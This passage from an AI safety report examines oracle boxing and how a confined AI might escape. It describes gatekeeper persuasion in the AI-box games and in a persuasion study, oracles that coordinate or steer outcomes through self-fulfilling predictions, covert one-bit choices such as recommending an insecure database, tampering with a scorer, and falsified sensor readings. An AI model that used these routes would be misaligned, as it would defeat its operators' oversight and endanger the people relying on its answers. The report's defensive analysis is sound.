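Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof simulation is "impossible, or at least pointless". To be useful to people, a system must affect them in some way, which requires at least that they can observe it. Once they do, information has left the simulation. The same reasoning applies to every oracle, because answers are information.

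An oracle can leak information without escaping. If a water company lets its oracle answer only yes or no when asked whether a particular main will burst, each answer carries at most one bit. That is too little to convey an argument for releasing the system, but a series of answers could still mislead the company about its pipes.

Chalmers reached his stronger conclusion by considering how a very capable system could influence the people watching it, who would probably keep some means of giving it more access. If it could talk to them, it could promise to cure diseases or end poverty. Even without conversation, a system that had read human texts could model human psychology and act in whatever way would persuade its observers to let it out.

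Keepers would therefore have to stop information from getting in as well as out. They would have to avoid communicating with the system, keep it ignorant of people, and remove any quirk in the simulation that hinted at a designer. Chalmers thought a system far above human level might find hints they had missed, and would almost certainly escape if it wanted to. This is a judgment about how well such a system could manipulate people, and he offered no proof.

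Keeping a system ignorant of people would also make it less useful as an oracle. An oracle that had never heard of people could say little about their water mains, and current language models already learn about people from enormous amounts of human writing. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom distrusted virtual worlds for systems that know about people. Such a system could suspect that it was being tested and behave well until it was released, so good behaviour in the simulation would be weak evidence of how it would behave outside.

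Virtual worlds are more promising for studying early systems than for confining an oracle in regular use. Chalmers suggested running the AI's own processing separately from the simulated world. The system would then not encounter that processing as it explored the world, which would make the processing harder for it to alter.

### Limited and superintelligent systems

The proof about Harm depends little on how intelligent a program is, since it applies to any class of programs general enough to include HaltHarm. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use phones every day without a formal guarantee that the phones are safe. Yuan (2021) reports that Alfonseca thinks full control of even a human-level system would be impossible, and that he asks whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Prisons don't achieve full control either, but they hold most of their prisoners.

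A small error rate is less reassuring when the system being checked is more intelligent. A checker that is wrong about one program in a billion may be good enough for programs written for ordinary purposes, but a superintelligent system might search for the programs it gets wrong. Melo and colleagues describe an extreme case, a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A limited oracle is less likely to find such a case. A checker that rejects whatever it cannot prove safe would be a better defence against both kinds of system, although it might reject every system capable enough to be useful.

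The guarantees of seL4 hold against a program of any intelligence as long as their assumptions are true. A superintelligent system would be more likely than a weaker one to find a hardware fault or an overlooked channel that makes an assumption false, and the proofs do not measure that risk.

Chalmers's argument depends much more on the system's abilities. For a superintelligent oracle, it rules out a box that is both useful and completely sealed, so the oracle's safety would depend partly on what people do with its answers. Chalmers thought it reasonable to expect an initial period in which people could observe weaker systems in a virtual world without giving them control, and he considered this almost certainly safer than giving them physical bodies. Neither argument shows that a box around a limited oracle will fail.

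## The answers as a way to do harm

Even if the isolation is perfect and only approved answers leave the machine, the oracle could still persuade a gatekeeper to release it, or give advice that people follow in good faith and later regret. The remaining precautions therefore concern the answers, such as how long they may be and what reward the oracle receives for them.

### The AI-box experiments

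Eliezer Yudkowsky tested the danger of persuasion in 2002 with a role-playing game now called the AI-box experiment. He had been arguing with people who thought that nothing a boxed AI said could make them release it once they had resolved not to. Yudkowsky played the AI and his opponent played the gatekeeper. They talked in a private text chat for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky had to pay the gatekeeper a small sum if he failed to get out. Nathan Russell let him out in March, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean let him out in July, with $20 at stake.

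The first two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time, and Yudkowsky wrote a full set afterwards. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI, so a trick does not count. The AI player may lie, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply that he has supplied one, and both then treat the cure as real.

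Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky did not want doubters to read an argument that had worked on somebody else and decide it would never have worked on them. But the rule also hides which arguments worked, which a laboratory would need to know to train its gatekeepers.

Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger stakes. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped. Others have kept playing. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one defeat. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player called Tuxedage claims that winning is much easier than most people assume. He also found Yudkowsky's rules lacking and changed them.

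Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. He won three of five games, which is weak evidence of how often a gatekeeper would give in, particularly as the players were volunteers who already found the question interesting. A gatekeeper who gave in lost some pride and money he could afford to lose, while a real one would risk a disaster. Without transcripts, nobody else can judge whether the winning argument would have worked on a trained guard or only on someone who enjoys thought experiments.

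The rules also make the game unlike a real laboratory, in ways that favour both sides. The AI player can invent evidence and test results, and the gatekeeper has nobody to consult. But the AI player is only human, and the less obvious ways in which a real system might escape don't count as wins. Under Yudkowsky's rules, a gatekeeper who accepts the blueprint of a dangerous machine has not lost. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which the AI player could also win by giving the gatekeeper something harmful of this kind, as judged by a third person reading the chat. That variant would be a closer model of an oracle, since people would consult an oracle to get its blueprints.

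The games show that a person who has decided to say no cannot always be relied on to do so, and one release would have been enough to show this. Because a person played the AI in every game, they do not show how persuasive an AI is.

### Measuring how well AI persuades

Much better evidence on that question arrived in June 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A computer then paired them at random with an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. They rated the proposal again after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political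 topic.

The human persuaders ranged from members of an online survey panel to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Most groups could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved its listeners towards the proposal, compared with the control conversation.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
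|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of paid preparation in total | 9.7 |
| AI models | Told to persuade by providing information | About 13 |

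Debaters who returned for coaching could chat with the AI that had beaten them, see its instructions, and look up what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. Hackenburg and colleagues assessed 275 people individually in the first two experiments, and none had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

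The AI's advantage depended on how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

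This supports shorter answers, one of the precautions recommended in *An AI-in-a-box success model*, but it also shows how limited that precaution is. An AI that writes short, slow messages still persuades about as well as a champion debater, and a laboratory would not normally let a champion debater spend all day urging its guards to release a dangerous system.

The fourth experiment measured actual donations. Participants talked to an AI model or a professional fundraiser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. The fundraisers' firm had collected for the charity for seven years.

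These participants were not acting as gatekeepers. They had not been told to refuse or warned that their partner might be hostile, and they had little to lose by changing their minds. Getting someone to donate £1 or move 13 points on a question of public policy is much easier than getting a trained employee to break the central rule of her job and let an AI out of its box. The experiments show that current models can out-argue skilled people in text, but they do not measure how likely a gatekeeper would be to release such a model.

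Expertise may protect gatekeepers only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among listeners who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations had disappeared. A laboratory might therefore make gatekeepers wait before acting on any request for more access. But the study didn't measure how much the effect fades over a few days, which is the kind of delay a working laboratory might accept. The delay is also no use if the oracle can continue the conversation while the gatekeeper waits.

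Training might make gatekeepers more resistant, but this study coached only the persuaders, so it gives no direct evidence either way. A laboratory would be unwise to rely on training when it can change what the oracle is able to say.

### Letting the oracle say very little

The low-bandwidth oracle is the extreme case of keeping answers short. Before asking a question, the operators write a list L = {l₁, l₂, …, lₘ} of permitted answers, and the oracle can only pick one. The operators leave out e, the message that would get the oracle released in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model. The simplest version permits only "yes" and "no".

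The operators could write every answer on the list by hand. If they want the oracle to answer in its own words, they could instead estimate K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permit only messages shorter than K. Nobody knows how to make that estimate for a system much cleverer than its readers. A prudent operator would therefore set a very low limit, which would rule out useful answers.

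An answer's length is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one item from a list of 2ᵇ takes b bits. If a water company asks which of its 1,024 mains will burst first, the answer takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Twenty yes/no answers allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different sequences. A single "yes" means little, but the whole sequence could spell out a short message or steer a series of decisions.

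Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example of how safe answers can combine into an unsafe one. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to 5 bits but need a 10-bit answer. They might ask one oracle for the first half and a second oracle for the rest. Each half is one of 32 safe messages, but together they form one of 1,024 messages that nobody has checked. If any of those is dangerous, each oracle can supply half of it, and both would gain if it led to their release.

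The remedy is to check each part of the answer before asking for the next. The water company could divide its network into 32 districts with 32 mains each and first ask which district will have the first burst. Once it knows the true district, it can reward the first oracle, shut it down, and ask a second oracle about the mains there. The first oracle then gains nothing by helping the second. But the company learns the true district only when a main bursts, and by then it no longer needs the second answer. The procedure works best for problems that people can check one step at a time, such as a long calculation.

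A single oracle that answers many questions raises the same problem if it cares about its total reward, because it could give a series of answers that are each harmless but harmful together. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the oracle to be myopic.

People can also defeat the limit themselves. Someone who wants a computer program from a yes/no oracle can ask whether the first bit of the program is 1, then ask about the second, and so on. A one-kilobyte program would take 8,192 questions, which another program could ask in a few seconds. A limit on each answer is therefore of little use without a limit on the number of questions and some control over what people ask.

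### Predictions that change what they predict

A further problem is that operators read every answer from a low-bandwidth oracle, so its answers may affect the events that determine its reward.

Suppose the water company rewards its oracle when the main it names bursts. The company sends a crew to replace any main the oracle names, so the new pipe holds and the oracle gets no reward. It would do better to name a main that is slightly less likely to burst but lies under a railway, where no crew can dig this winter. The oracle would then be steering the company away from the repairs it most needs, even if the oracle had no plan to escape and no dislike of its owners.

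An oracle's prediction can also bring about the predicted result. If an oracle announces that a certain share price will rise, investors may buy the share and make the announcement true. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the worst questions to be those where the oracle can make an unlikely result likely by naming it. In those cases, the oracle is choosing the outcome through its answer.

They recommend "top answer preserving" questions, whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it. One example is asking which of two drafts of a contract contains an arithmetical mistake, since the mistake is there whatever the oracle replies. The question about mains is not top answer preserving, because the company acts on the reply.

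Operators can grade some answers only by comparing them with alternatives. If an oracle picks a research project from a list and the operators fund it, they may see a good result without knowing whether another project would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second project at random and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. Judges can use their own opinion of which project did better, so the method allows questions that can't be graded automatically. But it doubles the cost, and it rewards the oracle for pleasing the judges.

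### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle avoids these problems by separating the answers that people read from the answers that earn a reward. After the oracle answers, a random process hides the answer with a small probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure event, E.

Usually there is no erasure. The system then gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down, and only afterwards do people read the answer. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits to see what happens in the world, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

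R = I_E S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity the operators asked about, such as the number of leaks on a main next year, and o is the oracle's answer. I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which grades predictions so that the oracle's expected score is highest when it reports the true expected value of F.

A common choice is S = −(F − o)², which penalises the square of the error. Suppose a main will have either 4 or 8 leaks, with equal probability. An answer of 6 is wrong by 2 either way, so its expected score is −4. An answer of 8 is right half the time and wrong by 4 the other half, so its expected score is −8. The oracle does best by answering 6, the average.

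Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general recipe for such rules. For any strictly convex function g with derivative g′, the rule

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o)

is proper. With g(o) = o² it becomes 2Fo − o², which equals F² − (F − o)². The extra F² makes no difference to the best answer, because the oracle cannot change F with an answer that nobody reads. A variant of the rule gets the oracle to name the most likely event and to state an honest probability for it.

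Manipulation earns nothing because of the factor I_E. The oracle's expected reward is

P(E) × (expected score if there is an erasure) + (1 − P(E)) × 0

A message can persuade a gatekeeper only if she reads it, and the reward is zero whenever she does. When the oracle can earn a reward, its message goes to a scoring program that compares numbers, so a threat or a promise would be a bad prediction. The probability P(E) changes the size of the expected reward but not which answer is best. The best answer is always E(F|E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

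The counterfactual oracle can also give long answers. Its design removes the reason for manipulation, so the operators do not need to limit the length of its answers to prevent it. They can ask many questions at once and add up the scores.

The argument assumes that the oracle cares only about this reward and nothing beyond the episode, since a system that wanted to be free for some other purpose would give up the reward. The scoring program also has to be secure. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a scorer worked, according to METR, so an oracle might also interfere with its own scorer if it could. Finally, the operators must keep erased answers secret even in an emergency. If the oracle expects staff to sometimes read an erased answer, manipulating them can again increase its reward.

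The low-bandwidth oracle is more robust than the counterfactual oracle in one respect. A list of permitted answers restricts a system even if its goals are completely different from its makers', whereas the counterfactual reward does not influence a system that does not want it.

### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a small experiment to show how the counterfactual design handles predictions that affect the outcome being predicted. They invented 26 companies and trained a simple neural network to predict each one's profit. If nobody saw the prediction, company i made a profit of 26 − i. If the prediction became public, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted profit.

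Company 20 makes a profit of 6 if nobody sees a prediction. Suppose that the oracle predicts 6 and the prediction becomes public. The actual profit is then

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8

The published prediction is therefore too low by 1.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would look for a prediction x that makes itself true. Solving x = 4.2 + 0.6x gives x = 10.5. If the oracle published 10.5, the profit would be exactly 10.5, and the oracle would get a perfect score for a prediction that had raised the company's profit by 75%.

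The network learned only from erased predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published predictions did not, because it kept predicting what would have happened if nobody had seen the prediction, as it was designed to. The experiment illustrates the mathematics well but provides little evidence about safety, because a network with one small hidden layer that outputs a profit figure could not have manipulated anyone, whatever it was rewarded for.

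A prediction of what would happen if nobody read the answer is more useful for some decisions than for others. An investor wants to know what the company will actually earn, so an answer of 6 misleads her unless she can work out the market's reaction herself. Such a prediction is more useful to the water company, which wants to know which mains will burst if it does nothing. A counterfactual oracle has no reason to avoid naming the mains that crews can reach.

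### What the unread answers cost

A counterfactual oracle can answer only questions that an automatic system can score later. It could predict the number of leaks on a main, but it could not usefully say whether a new maintenance policy is wise unless somebody first defined "wise" in measurable terms. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, asking whether a medical treatment will work produces useful information only if, after an erasure, doctors try the treatment and report the result to the scoring system.

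If the operators erase one answer in a hundred, a company that asks 1,000 questions should expect to lose about ten answers. It cannot choose which ten, and it may not ask another oracle the same question instead, because if the first oracle expected that, its best prediction would describe a world where people read the second oracle's answer, and the second oracle might have reasons to influence that world. The water company would have to get through some winters without a forecast while the scoring system counted the bursts.

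The oracle also learns slowly, because only the erased answers give it feedback. At an erasure rate of one in a hundred, collecting 500 graded answers takes about 50,000 questions. Operators could use a higher erasure rate during training and lower it later. They might also train the oracle on past events whose outcomes they know, although those records come from a world where people did read and act on forecasts.

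The design can still work for forecasting, where questions are plentiful and outcomes are easy to measure. It is poorly suited to what people most want from a very capable oracle, such as a plan or a new scientific idea. A plan's value appears only when someone reads it and carries it out.

### Checking answers and asking several oracles

In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also discussed checking answers at random and comparing several oracles as precautions. Both let people read every answer without limiting the oracle to a short list of possible answers.

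In random checking, as in a tax audit, the operators verify a small share of the answers and punish any false one heavily. Suppose an honest answer earns a reward of 0.9, while a more attractive false answer earns 1 if nobody checks it and 0 if somebody does. If the operators check a share p of answers, the false answer earns 1 − p on average, which is more than 0.9 whenever p is less than 0.1. The operators would therefore have to check more than one answer in ten to make honesty the better choice. If an honest answer earned 0.99, checking just over one in a hundred would be enough. Checking a small share of answers therefore works only if honest answers earn nearly as much as attractive false ones.

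The audit works only on answers that people can verify, and an oracle might recognise which answers they can't. It could then answer arithmetic questions truthfully but lie about long-term strategy. Machine-checked proofs do not have this weakness, because a short program can verify them all. Punishment may also come too late, since a check made after a false answer has got the oracle released would no longer deter it. And an audit for truth would pass the recommendation to wire live pressure sensors to the machine, because the sensors would improve the forecasts.

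Comparing oracles relies on most questions having many wrong answers and only one right one. If two oracles choose independently and at random among the 1,023 wrong mains, they will agree about one time in a thousand. Disagreement would show the company that at least one of them is wrong. The comparison is weakest for yes/no questions, whose answers are otherwise the safest, because each has only one wrong answer and two lying oracles will always agree.

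It is also hard to make the oracles independent. Two copies of one model would probably make the same mistakes because they have the same training, and even different models may have learned from much the same text. Keeping the oracles apart would not necessarily stop them from coordinating, because each could reason about what a similar system would do. They could tell the same lie if one wrong answer stood out as the obvious choice.

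A comment in the forum discussion *Oracle paper* extends this point to counterfactual oracles and to any oracle that cares only about one episode. An oracle may treat its own choice as evidence, though not a cause, of what similar oracles have already done. If it sends a message that could free it, it may think it more likely that an earlier oracle sent such a message, escaped, and is ready to rescue others just before shutdown. The commenter isn't sure that a superintelligent system would reason this way, and no experiment settles the matter. Operators could weaken the argument by using few oracles and avoiding similar ones.

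### One bit of choice

The limits on length are all based on the assumption that an oracle with less choice can do less harm. *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) develops this assumption into a method for getting useful answers from a powerful but untrusted system. The operators define what counts as a good enough answer, then add a randomly chosen requirement that very few answers meet. The oracle's answer has to satisfy both.

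For example, suppose that a billion plans would solve a problem and a thousand of them are secretly dangerous. The operators add a random requirement that only one plan in 100 million meets. About ten plans should meet it, and the chance that any of them is dangerous is about one in 100,000, so the oracle can still choose among them but will probably have no dangerous plan to pick.

The method depends on dangerous plans being rare, and the writer Gwern disputes that they are in the discussion of *How to safely use an optimizer*. He argues that computer systems are insecure by default and that securing them takes deliberate work, so a plan can be dangerous simply because it leaves something out. In his example, operators ask an oracle for a plan to cure cancer, inspect it closely and find nothing suspicious. The plan uses an ordinary database but never mentions changing the default password.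 Outsiders find the database within hours and copy the oracle's own files from it, and soon thousands of people are running the system without any safety measures.

Gwern then supposes that the oracle is slightly hostile and can make one binary choice without anyone noticing. The plan needs a database, and MongoDB and PostgreSQL are both respectable products, but Gwern thinks MongoDB is much more likely to end up with an insecure default setting. The oracle always recommends MongoDB and gives true reasons for it. This one choice turns a small chance of release into a large one, because the operators see the same sensible advice every time and sooner or later somebody leaves the insecure default in place.

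Fischer replied that this is an ordinary security problem with human intruders as the opponents, and that operators could solve it by keeping the oracle off the internet and running the cancer project on other machines. He also thought it would be a great gain if an oracle's plan contained only ordinary mistakes, because the operators would no longer face a superintelligent enemy. Both replies are reasonable. Gwern answered that people had also been expected to keep language models off the internet, and had connected them anyway.

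Another reader found a more technical fault in the example. Fischer's method does not let the oracle pick any bit it likes. If two plans survive the random requirement, the oracle chooses between those two, and they will probably not differ in the one detail that matters. To choose the database every time, the oracle would need far more than one bit of freedom over the whole plan. This is a good defence of Fischer's method if dangerous plans are rare. If half of all good enough plans leave the database open, some of them will almost certainly survive.

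The defence does not work when a low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a list that people wrote. Operators who can't decide between two databases may well put exactly those two on the list, because people ask about choices that matter to them. The oracle can then use its one bit where it can do the most damage. It can also use silence to do harm. A reader pointed out in the same discussion that an oracle that may decline to answer has a further bit to use with every question, even if the operators reject any answer that looks suspicious.

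An oracle limited to b bits can send at most 2ᵇ different messages, and if that number is small, it is unlikely that one of them is a persuasive speech. But the harm depends on what people do after each message, which the number of bits doesn't measure. A list of two answers is safe only if the operators could accept the consequences of either one, including consequences that the oracle can foresee and they cannot.

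## Limited power and slightly wrong goals

Choosing between two databases gives an oracle very little power, but that choice could be enough to get it released. This complicates the argument in *An AI-in-a-box success model*, which relies partly on limited power to keep small goal errors from doing much harm. Developers can limit what a system can do, how hard it searches for the best option, and how much depends on any one answer.

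A box limits an oracle's actions, but not how hard it searches or how much is at stake in its answers. Even in a perfect box, an oracle can search as hard as its computer allows, and a one-word answer can determine whether the water company drains a reservoir. The company can limit the oracle's actions further by letting it recommend only which repair crew to move next. It can limit the search by having the oracle stop at the first recommendation that is good enough, and the stakes by trying each recommendation for a week and reversing it if the results are poor.

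A limit on actions, such as a list of permitted answers, restricts even a hostile system. The size of the goal error matters only when some available actions are dangerous. A hostile system would look for those actions, while a slightly misaligned one would choose them only if they scored well under its goal. Pessimists think that such actions often score well and that a strong search will find them.

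### How a hard search magnifies an error

Goodhart's law is that a stand-in for a goal fails under hard optimisation, and it applies to simple measures as well as to human values. Suppose the water company rewards its oracle for reducing the number of leaks that customers report. In ordinary years, fewer reports mean fewer leaks, and a weak search for ways to reduce reports will find repairs. A stronger search may find that closing the telephone line is cheaper. The number of reports was an accurate measure for the options people had already tried, but the stronger search went beyond those options.

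Moral views can diverge in the same way. *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) gives the example of religious and rule-based moralities, which agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, the religious morality leads to everybody singing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and the rule-based one leads to everybody being a libertarian.

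Eliezer Yudkowsky made the strongest version of this argument in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claimed that losing any one of several parts of human value would make the future worthless, even if a system kept all the others. A mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one ideal experience forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not real discoveries, might spend its time having that feeling without discovering anything. Yudkowsky allowed that losing some other parts would do less damage, and he admitted that a full defence of his claim would need most of his earlier writing.

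His examples concern a mind that permanently decides what happens to everything within its reach. A system that only ranks water mains could lack any sense of boredom without ruining the future, so the essay is a much stronger argument against releasing a slightly wrong system than against questioning one in a box. The argument applies to an oracle only to the extent that people let its answers decide large matters.

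### A model of an incomplete goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled the worry mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by L numbers, called attributes. A person wants each attribute to be as high as possible, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The person gives a machine a goal that counts only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps adjusting the world to score better.

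Their first theorem is that if the machine reaches a final state, every attribute missing from its goal has fallen to its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could still get a higher score by lowering a missing attribute and using the freed resources on an attribute in its goal, so it would not have reached a final state.

The lowest possible value of a missing attribute might still be tolerable. In their second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under two conditions the person's welfare eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the goal counts and however the machine optimises. First, any change to the world, taken far enough, must become either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. A defender of boxing can accept both theorems, because a good box would stop the missing attributes from falling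 far, so the second condition would not hold.

In their main example, a website recommends posts to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the goal because those are easier to measure. Total welfare rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes they could have chosen.

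A smaller example, invented for this report, shows how much a limit on actions can help. The water company has ten crews. It assigns x of them to repair mains and y to test the water for contamination, so x + y = 10. The true value of their work is √x + √y, so each extra crew on a job adds less than the one before, and the best division is five and five. The oracle's goal depends only on burst mains, so the oracle always recommends moving another crew from testing to repairs.

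| Crews on mains (x) | Crews testing water (y) | True value | Lost in the last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | – |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 0.84 |

An oracle with full control of the crews would reduce the value from 4.47 to 3.16, a loss of 29%. An oracle that could move only one crew would reduce it to 4.45, a loss of 0.5%. That oracle would move a fifth of the crews needed to produce the worst result, but do less than 2% of the damage. The loss is small because, at the best division, an extra crew is worth the same on either job, so moving one crew adds nearly as much value to one job as it takes from the other.

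This is the strongest case for the limited-power argument, but it depends on how the company's crews are divided at the start. If only one crew is testing water, moving that crew causes a loss of 0.84, about 37 times the loss from the first move in the table. If the company starts with three crews on mains and seven on tests, the oracle's first two moves help. The recommendation system's early gains have the same explanation.

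The argument also depends on value changing gradually. Suppose the company needs all five of its crews to test its treatment plants. Moving one crew leaves a plant untested, and an outbreak of disease follows. The oracle could cause this without intending the outbreak or even knowing about it, because its goal takes no account of testing. The company might still call control of one crew a small amount of power, but it can't judge that reliably without knowing where the threshold is. Water systems have many such thresholds, such as the level at which a dam overflows.

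### What makes an error small

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that small differences in values may not be catastrophic. She points out that people disagree even after a lot of thought, and that one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the thinking went, so human values are a region rather than a single point. Leaving the future to an AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to other people. A somewhat larger region also contains bad values whose holders behave well because it benefits them, as most ill-intentioned people do. Grace expects this second region to be smaller for a very capable AI.

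Grace also doubts that training makes the kind of mistake Yudkowsky described. Someone listing human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. But a program trained on many photographs of faces almost never leaves the nose out. If training captures values as well as it captures faces, the errors should be slight, and she cannot think of a slight error that would be disastrous. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the intended goal, because its real values could be almost anything.

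One kind of small error is harmless however hard the system searches. Let U be the true value of each outcome and U′ the value that the system has learned. Suppose they never differ by more than ε. If a* is the best outcome and a′ is the one the system prefers, then

U(a′) ≥ U′(a′) − ε ≥ U′(a*) − ε ≥ U(a*) − 2ε

An oracle that misjudges every repair plan by at most one point out of 100 will therefore choose a plan at most two points worse than the best. The forum post *On the fragility of values* similarly concludes that if a foreign goal is added to a complete and correct set of values but counts for little, the future should still be good. According to the post, values are fragile mainly when somebody has to define them.

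Training usually makes errors small on average, which is a much weaker guarantee than making every error small. Suppose an oracle scores a million plans and gets all but one exactly right. It gives the remaining plan a score of 100, but that plan's true value is −1,000. The average error is about a thousandth of a point, yet an oracle that compares all million plans will choose the bad one if no other plan scores as high. An oracle that looks at 1,000 plans chosen at random has a one in 1,000 chance of finding it. Searching fewer plans therefore reduces the risk, while reducing the average error further hardly helps.

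The bad plan might be to adjust the pressure sensors so that failing mains appear sound. An engineer who grades plans by their sensor readings would give this one full marks. Grace's comparison with faces is inconclusive, because a program that imitates typical faces does not search for the image with the highest possible score. A program that did might find an image that scores highly but looks nothing like a face.

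A fairly small error that affects only one situation can also have severe consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a system that can earn a large reward, M, by reaching a final goal. The flawed version of the reward is correct everywhere except at an intermediate step, where it gives M/20, as if the step were valuable in itself. After reaching the final goal, the system must spend a long period in an ordinary state before it can earn M again. If that period lasted 100 turns with no reward, the system would average about M/100 per turn by pursuing the goal and M/20 by staying at the intermediate step, so it would stay there and never reach the goal its makers intended.

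A value left out of a system's goal can survive if it is a by-product of something the system does pursue. A reader of *On the fragility of values* objected that the modern world produces plenty of carbon dioxide without trying to maximise it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model largely excludes this possibility, because raising any attribute in it uses up resources that the others need.

### Capability as the source of danger

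*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the most direct case that limiting a system's ability keeps people safe. It studies goals that are fixed in advance and judge a system by outcomes. An untrained robot given such a goal falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot given an arbitrary goal rearranges the world to suit it. The paper defines a catastrophe as an average result below a safety threshold. This threshold lies between the harmless result of acting without any information and the terrible result of skilfully pursuing an arbitrary goal.

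Their example is a program that manages an electricity grid. Its goal is to reduce the number of outages while its software keeps passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the program loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its software still passes, and the grid is now at risk of a much larger blackout. A program that made random changes would be unlikely to get any of them accepted.

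The main theorem concerns how much information about people's real preferences a goal must contain if a very capable system is to pursue it safely:

information needed ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here p is a capable system's highest probability of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. V† is the safety threshold, and V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true value when the system pursues the best goal anyone could choose without information. D measures how far apart two probabilities are, in bits. The requirement is large if each particular outcome is hard to attain or if pursuing an uninformed goal nearly always goes badly.

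Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a goal might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the first choices prove unattainable. No one could specify a goal that long, but D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each takes to describe. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for V̄ + σ̄/2 and p equal to one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the requirement is 2.3 million bits, or roughly 0.3 megabytes. The theorem gives only a minimum, so meeting it would not make a goal safe. But the requirement becomes impossible to meet only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare, and the paper gives reasons to think they are but does not measure how rare. It also notes that most published cases of systems exploiting a flawed reward have been benign.

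Their second result supports boxing more directly. They call it Goldilocks' law because the right amount of capability is neither too much nor too little. The system balances its score against how far its behaviour departs from a safe baseline, and λ sets the weight given to the score. If some baseline policies are better than others, then some goal and some positive λ produce better results than the baseline, however little information people can supply about their preferences.

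The theorem does not show how to find λ, and it guarantees only that a suitable goal exists, not that every slightly wrong goal is suitable. Developers could raise λ a little at a time until the results got worse. That would be reasonable for the ten crews in the table, but it could be fatal if the first sign of trouble were an outbreak. Companies already do something similar when they keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself during training or stop training early.

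### Choosing at random from the better answers

A quantilizer is a system that limits its own search in a way that lets people calculate the risk. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem using the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, whose goal doesn't account for whether it causes a crash.

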